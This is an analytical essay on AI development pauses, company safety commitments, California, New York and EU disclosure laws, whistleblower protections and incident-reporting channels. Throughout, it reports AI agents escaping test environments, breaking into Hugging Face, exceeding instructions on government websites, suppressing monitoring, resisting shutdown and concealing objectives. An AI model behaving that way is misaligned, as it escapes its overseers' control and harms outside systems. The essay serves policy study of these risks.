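Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views on X by 9 September and more than 150 million a day later. The site counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person may account for many views, and some people who were shown the post will not have read it. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators the following week. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for an international treaty.

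It is much harder to say whether the posts changed what people think. Serazio cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 as evidence that AI was already deeply unpopular, and Axios reported that Americans had been turning against it because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Many other events within a few weeks could also have changed opinions. PBS recalled that in the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Meta admitted a similar incident. More than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter in July asking the US government to slow development, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution" in the same week that Coxon resigned.

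Polls from June and October therefore can't isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation. Suppose 50% of Americans were worried about extinction in June and 60% in October. If the share had already been rising by two points a month, it would have reached 58% anyway, and the other two points could have come from any of these events or from chance. With 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference.

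A poll that was already under way on 8 September would be more informative, because pollsters could compare people interviewed in the three days before the announcement with those interviewed in the three days after, provided the two groups were otherwise similar. Even this would measure only the combined effect of Coxon, Hubinger and the news coverage. To learn whether Hubinger's number made a difference, an experimenter could show people Coxon's post alone, the same post with Hubinger's reply, or the reply without the percentage, and ask them the same questions that day and three months later.

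## Voluntary pauses and slowdowns in AI development

A company risks almost nothing by signing a letter about AI, but it can lose sales and its lead over rivals by halting its own work. People therefore have more reason to believe a company's warning if the company also pauses. A pause also gives researchers time to study the danger or prepare for it.

Suppose a six-week delay loses a company $2 billion in sales and earns it $1 billion in goodwill. A company that didn't believe its own warning probably wouldn't pause, because pausing would leave it $1 billion worse off. If the goodwill were worth $3 billion, even an insincere company would gain by pausing.

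A pause can hurt the company that makes it without making anyone safer. If rivals carry on, one of them may release an equally dangerous model just as soon. If nobody can verify that the company has stopped, its rivals have little reason to stop too. And if the company hasn't planned how to use the extra time, it will face the same danger when the pause ends.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and said governments should step in if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. They proposed that laboratories and outside experts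 use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No leading company announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter that called for one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI might have given up little by agreeing. Musk, who had signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

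Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

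This is a good argument about experiments such as the shutdown test, which need a model capable of resisting. But the signatories had also asked for shared rules and independent audits, and companies could have started on those with weaker models. Amodei's own first step in 2026 was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. If the company had tried this in 2023, the evaluators would have had three years of practice before the alarming incidents of summer 2026.

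### Asking for the means to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together.

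PBS, apparently describing the same statement, said that more than 1,300 AI workers had asked the government to slow development. That misses the difference between wanting to be able to slow development and wanting to slow it now. Someone who wants companies to go at full speed until a particular danger appears could sign the July statement.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. When leaders of rival companies sign the same sentence, each learns that the others are worried too, and some models of firms in a race suggest that knowing this can make restraint easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

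### What Anthropic did alone

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not give a probability, so readers could not tell whether he thought this was likely or merely possible.

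Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. He said that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work. He proposed five principles for legislation and announced further steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Parekh (2026) lists these steps in a newsletter article, *AI*, and notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

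| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Begun |
| Delay training the next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way, with a possible extension in January |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
| Hold back general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | In force until its filters against misuse improve |
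| Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before such use | Lawmakers | Proposed |
| Block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities | Lawmakers | Proposed |
| Coordinate with China | Governments | Some cooperation, including a hotline for reporting incidents |

Some headlines, such as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), mentioned only the pause in releases. But delaying training and delaying release address different dangers. Holding back a finished model reduces misuse by customers but, as Anthropic had told Axios a week earlier, doesn't make the model itself safe.

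Anthropic planned work for the six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may set the company back more than the delay, because the staff who have moved are no longer making models more capable.

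Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. Amodei's statement may well be accurate, since a discovery is not an incident, but he could have prevented some suspicion by saying whether the discoveries had influenced the decision.

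### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could help verify a pause, because someone with employee-like access can see whether a training run has stopped. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are present in banks because governments require them and can punish the bank. He asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the staff around them, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If the company's investors pay them competitive salaries, they aren't independent. He thinks the result would look less like bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

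METR, the evaluator that Amodei names as an example, announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It can probably afford a serious team, although the sum doesn't show how independent that team would be. METR also disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, evaluators who can see everything an employee can give attackers another way to reach a company's information, so their security has to be as good as the company's.

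Karpf's objection is strongest when an evaluator and the company disagree. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. If their contract let them publish their reasons for disagreeing when that happened, it would be harder to remove them quietly, even before any law required their presence.

### How much time a short delay buys

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this goal with the 14-day wait. If AI that people can no longer stop is six generations of models away, six such waits would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants lawmakers to impose, would add 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to his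 goal. Even these totals overstate the delay, because companies can keep improving their models by other means during each wait.

However, Amodei regards even six weeks as a large sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Both views fit a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan. The model covers three companies during the period between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule held all three to the same pace, chosen for their joint benefit, it would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The 75% comes from a scenario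 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgment rather than a measurement.

In Gan's example, the length of the period in months, T, depends on x, the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5 / x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Racing companies use half their computing power this way, so x is 0.5 and T is 18 months. Halving x to 0.25 lengthens T only to 22.1 months, partly because computing power doubles every six months, which offsets much of the cut. To lengthen T to 69 months, which nearly removes the danger in this model, companies would have to cut x to about 0.06%, which is close to a halt.

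By Gan's figures, each month of safety research reduces the danger still ahead by about 8%, so six weeks reduce it by about 11%. If all three companies paused for six weeks at the start, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%, or to about 74% if only one paused. These rough estimates leave out the danger from models already in use during the pause and the extra computing power companies would have when they resumed. Without any safety research, a pause could increase the danger, because people would be exposed to the existing models for longer.

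A short pause by a single company does little directly to improve safety. In Gan's model, when one company permanently adopts a slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Häggström nevertheless thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", a position the writer Scott Alexander has argued against. Gan's model does not cover the raising of awareness. No leading company has yet halted completely and explained why, but doing so might affect voters and governments much more than it affects rivals' research.

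### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

OpenAI has halted training twice, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first halt came in July, after the Hugging Face attack. The second came in September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, for example, the agents found developer keys for government data, though they collected only public information.

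OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Outsiders can't check a company's confidence, but they could have checked a more specific condition, such as an evaluator trying a stated number of times to get an agent out of its test environment and failing each time. The July halt is consistent with Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI went on training the same model after the attack, since OpenAI could have stopped and then resumed.

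OpenAI later described the September halt somewhat differently. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) reports OpenAI saying that it paused after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Both problems may have contributed. A company that wants others to learn from a pause, or to give it credit for one, should state which finding led to it.

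In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that all AI developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented the idea as company policy. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

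They want to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. If it reads N tokens and gives the i-th one a probability of p_i before seeing it, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative capabilities when they reach about 0.68 to 0.7.

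Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that the companies' scores are not comparable because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula, before the minus sign is applied, is −1,050 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores are 0.75 and 0.66. A limit of 0.7 would stop the second model but not the first. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, since the character count is the same for every model, and using text that none of the models has seen in training. Pachocki did mention "other measurements" besides perplexity.

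Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and researchers can test that. But no company has to change its plans until somebody sets a number for the limit and decides who will check it.

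OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for the company's own models: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. The new safety requirements that OpenAI mentioned to Axios six days later would act as a pause whenever a model failed them. One advantage of such requirements over a pause announced after an incident is that executives decide what counts as failure before they know how much a delay would cost.

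### Written promises to stop

AI companies have made such promises before and have since weakened some of them. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

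Later promises depended more on what rivals did. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would publicly acknowledge doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

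A company's promise to keep its safeguards only as long as other companies do is understandable if one company's restraint achieves little. But when every company makes its promise conditional in this way, the least careful company can release all the others from theirs. If each of four companies independently has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that all four do so is about 66%.

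On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the newest joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop for good if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Both statements are much weaker than the 2023 policy because neither specifies what observation would trigger the decision. An employee who thought it was time to stop could not use either statement to show that a condition for stopping had been met.

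### Whether the leader gains

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that a company winning the race benefits when everyone slows down. He wrote in September that all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November.

Karpf's objection applies to Amodei's waiting period, but much less to a fixed limit like the one OpenAI proposed. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead. If every company has to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, Anthropic keeps about the same lead, but if every company has to stop at the same level of capability, Anthropic stops first and the others catch up. Unless OpenAI corrects for tokens, its measure would also tend to stop Anthropic too early.

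The six-week delay is also evidence against Karpf's view, because it slows only Anthropic. Yet it may not have hurt the company's owners, since Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that lawsuits and strict laws had become less likely, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model was powerful. The rise doesn't measure how much the company will lose in sales because of the delay. But if executives expect their shares to rise when they announce a pause, a short pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems.

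Amodei defends staying at the front on the grounds that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. He concedes that a company that is behind can still do this to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this concession as a reason not to race for the lead. He argues that if Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, it can also pause for longer than six weeks.

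### Rivals in China

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly 12% to 23% of that lead, and only for one company, so his objection applies only weakly to what Anthropic has done so far.

It is much stronger against the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, which could use up the whole lead. He therefore also wants tighter controls on exports to China, and an agreement with its government if possible. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but soon afterwards told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

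OpenAI's plans show how hard it will be even for American companies to slow down. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, called for common measurements and incident reporting, but also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. *Pacing the Frontier* had warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. OpenAI hopes to use the automated researcher for safety work too, so the two aims aren't contradictory, but a rival could reasonably doubt that the company intends to slow down.

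### Delayed benefits and the next pause

A slowdown also delays any benefits from AI. Amodei makes this point himself, writing that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, delaying all AI progress by six weeks would mean about 115,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.0014 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible would expect the delay to cause deaths without preventing any.

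The actual harm from Anthropic's delay should be far smaller than in this example. Its existing models remain available, other companies are still working, and much medical progress depends on trials that a better model can't shorten by six weeks.

Pauses on weak evidence can also add up. A company that stopped for six weeks after each of ten ambiguous test results would lose 60 weeks, which is longer than the American lead over China. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. When the evidence is weaker, a company could stop only the activity that caused concern, such as letting agents search government websites, and continue the rest of its training.

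There is little sign so far that an unsuccessful call for a pause prevents later ones. Nobody heeded the 2023 letter, but three years later more than a thousand employees of the companies it addressed asked for ways to slow down. OpenAI's July halt did not stop it from halting again in September. The 2023 letter may have made later calls somewhat less credible, since Amodei felt he had to explain why slowing down made sense now when it had not then. We can't tell whether companies would have acted sooner if the first call had come later and with better evidence.

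In January Anthropic has to decide whether to extend its delay. If it resumes training, it could publish what it has improved since November and let its embedded evaluators say whether they agree. Otherwise, outsiders will not know what changed during the six weeks.

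## Legal duties, protected reporting and proposals for better channels

Anthropic can decide what to publish when its delay ends in January. Frontier-model laws in California and the EU already require other disclosures, and a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027. The laws' rules on incident reports mostly apply once harm has occurred, so companies can still choose not to disclose many hazards that are not yet established.

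### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York lawmakers amended the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

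| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trigger for an incident report | A "critical safety incident", which usually means that someone has died or been hurt | Largely as in California | A serious incident, such as a death, major damage or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
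| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or a similar authority for the 24-hour reports | A new state office | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What companies may keep from the public | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety | Largely as in California | Sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards |

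SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model and a person is hurt, a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt, or a catastrophic risk comes true. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

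The shutdown result therefore needs no incident report, since the researcher set up the test to see whether the model would resist. The Hugging Face break-in was a real attack on another company, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said it did not meet the threshold either. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily.

A company doesn't have to report a risk as an incident just because the expected harm is large. Suppose a company estimates from its tests that there is a 10% chance its model will help someone do $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, but the company has no incident to report because nothing has happened yet. The 24-hour rule also applies only after the company has discovered a critical safety incident.

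Some unestablished hazards have to appear in other documents. When a large company releases a new model in California, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of any such assessment of models it uses internally, normally every three months. Both duties apply however uncertain the hazard is. But the company writes the framework that determines what it assesses, so it could leave out the shutdown result if it did not regard the behaviour as a step towards catastrophe. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harms that build up through thousands of small incidents.

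The EU's code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to give the AI Office a detailed report around the time of release. The shutdown result would belong in that report, although the public might see only a summary.

New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Officials in New York will get earlier but less certain information. California lets companies amend a report as they learn more. New York lets a developer say what it doesn't know about an incident if somebody else has modified its model, according to the governor's memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

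SB 53 also requires large companies to follow the frameworks they publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Enforcing such promises makes them more valuable to the public but also gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

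Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This seems to apply to exaggeration as well as reassurance, so a company that invented a danger to advertise its model could be breaking the law. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so an honest false alarm should be safe if the company had reason to believe it at the time.

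### What protects an employee who warns

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, though the threat of losing them can be enough to keep people quiet. The company then released most former employees from the agreements.

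Companies have legitimate reasons to stop former employees from revealing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but a confidentiality agreement already covers such information. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism that reveals nothing secret, such as saying that the company releases its models too quickly.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, and SB 53 has since put only part of them into law.

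| What the letter asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for it | Companies can't use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting to managers or authorities |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Large companies must run an anonymous internal process and inform directors every quarter, but there is no independent body |
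| A culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets are safe | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | Nothing |

Protection for employees who publish confidential information is the hardest request to grant. An employee may decide too soon that the other processes have failed and reveal a dangerous detail. But without some protection of this kind, a company can ignore an internal report indefinitely.

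SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed this group. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025), written for a state assembly committee, described a draft that would also have protected contractors.

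Jacob Coxon would probably not have qualified, because he worked on pretraining and gave his warning on X. An embedded evaluator who works for another organisation would not qualify either. Other employees in California can rely on an older law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model is often legal. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

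Covered employees who report a hazard are protected if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if a careful follow-up later shows that there was no danger. To use the anonymous internal process, they need only believe in good faith that such a danger exists. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

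It is less clear how these words apply to an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a safety researcher has good evidence of a 3% chance that a model will cause thousands of deaths. The researcher's belief is reasonable, but a court might not consider a 3% chance a substantial danger. Because the law sets no minimum probability, researchers are less sure of protection when their evidence is more uncertain. Lawmakers could fix this by stating that a severe danger can be substantial even if it is unlikely.

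EU law is more generous in some ways. Its whistleblower directive protects people, including contractors and former staff, who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, so the directive doesn't cover hazards that break no rule either.

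### Risk disclosures for investors

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading in November 2026. US law forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. An employee who thinks Anthropic has told investors less than it knows about a danger may now be able to use that law.

Securities law also requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. In its prospectus, made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It said that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could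 undermine that work. It also said that models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

The decline in Anthropic's ability to measure alignment is useful information because companies have little reason to advertise such a specific weakness. If a model can hide bad behaviour, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

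Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But length is a poor measure of candour, since the section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to about 50,400 words, and few people think its machines threaten civilisation. Lawyers have reason to list every risk, because a company is more likely to be sued over a risk it omitted than over one that never materialised. As a result, readers can't easily tell which risks worry the company most.

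Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's prospectus played down the danger. On his reading, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He also says it presented recursive self-improvement as the core business plan, which supports the Center for AI Safety's charge that investors and the public heard different messages. He took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond taking in evaluators. About a month later, Anthropic did delay its next training run on its own, so the prospectus was a poor guide to how the company would respond to the danger.

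Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus says little about risks to everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so a company writing for them has little reason to distinguish an accident that bankrupts it from one that also ruins a country. Chakravorti proposes a second statement of risks, written for the public. This would be useful if companies had to give rough probabilities and say what would change those estimates. Without that requirement, it might become another long document that few people read.

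### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises deceived people. He wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

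Bonta uses some of OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. In October the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the attack.

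A company can't avoid this kind of suit just by keeping quiet, though other companies could conclude that publishing less is safer, which would be a bad result. The attack itself is central to the case, and OpenAI's victim knew about it. Bonta had also subpoenaed OpenAI beforehand, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and a subpoena can force a company to hand over findings it never published. The claim of deception depends on a gap between what OpenAI promised and what it knew, and publishing bad results narrows that gap.

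Still, companies have an incentive to stay quiet when a harm is unlikely. Suppose a company expects to lose $100 million on average if it publishes a worrying result, because people will quote the result in lawsuits. If it hides the result and the harm occurs, the hidden documents will come out and add $2 billion to its legal costs. Publishing is cheaper for the company only if the chance of harm is above 5%, but the public might want to know about a 1% chance.

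Lawmakers could reduce this problem by restricting how people use safety reports in court. In US aviation, for example, nobody may use the official investigators' accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, although the parties can still prove the same facts in other ways. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not stop the attorney general from using them against the company that sent them. The objection to stronger protection is that a negligent company could protect itself by reporting everything. Protecting the report, but not the underlying facts or conduct, would answer most of that objection.

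### Telling the people who can prepare

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent clearing house for evidence that a model can do something dangerous. Developers, outside testers and others would send their findings to a coordinator, who would pass the important ones to "defenders", such as a health agency or the makers of vulnerable software. The defenders would then investigate and prepare.

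A confidential channel for reporting what a model can do, whether or not it has hurt anyone, would fix the largest gap in SB 53. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic could have used such a channel to give biosecurity officials all the details of the result in which it could not rule out that the model would help with weapons. Confidentiality also gives rivals less reason to speed up, provided they don't find out about the report.

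Secrecy is also the main objection to the clearing house, because if it is part of a government, officials may prefer to exploit a weakness instead of repairing it. The NSA, for example, protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have reasons both to publish a flaw in encryption and to hide it. Computer security researchers often guard against delays in repairs by setting a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish. Ninety days is far too short to replace the world's encryption, but the coordinator could set a longer deadline for each finding and let an outside panel review any extension.

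### Reports from outside testers

Many people who find flaws in AI models don't work for the developer. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, point out that these testers may lose their accounts or face legal action for breaking a company's terms of use. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for good-faith testers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that passes each report to every company the flaw may affect. Sharing reports is important because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

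A company that runs its own reporting scheme can define "flaw" narrowly, for instance by accepting reports of stolen passwords but not of shutdown resistance. A shared centre would make that harder. If the law protects testers, an attacker who is caught could claim to have been testing. The rules could require testers to report promptly and take no more data than they need to demonstrate the flaw.

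The centre might also receive more weak reports than it can handle. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security flaws after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Assessing 1,000 reports at two hours each would take one person about a year. A standard form that requires exact instructions for repeating the flaw might cut that to 15 minutes each, or about six weeks in all. But such a form would favour flaws that are easy to repeat, so it would also need to record how many times the tester tried, to allow for behaviour that appears in only 6 runs out of 100.

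### Asking staff regularly

Caviola and colleagues suggest that institutions ask all their experts about risks. This would include people whom SB 53 does not protect, such as engineers who train models. Every three months, when a company prepares its summary for the state, it could ask its research staff which serious harm worries them most and how likely they think it is.

The company's lawyers would probably object to keeping several hundred written estimates, because anyone who later sued the company could pick out the one employee who foresaw the accident and leave out the many who worried about something else. Managers might respond by hinting that short answers are best. An outside evaluator could collect the answers and give the company and the state only totals and descriptions of the hazards, though a court might still order the evaluator to hand over the originals. Many answers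 will be vague or repetitive, but that matters less than it does for a public centre, because the evaluator can go back to the same person and ask what they saw.

### Sharing incidents and near misses

Since 1976 NASA has run a system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who report an accidental violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system appeals to pilots partly because NASA, which receives the reports, can't punish them.

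AI companies could report escapes from test environments in the same way, even when nobody was hurt. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said its members had agreed to share information with each other about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. However, these companies control what anyone else learns.

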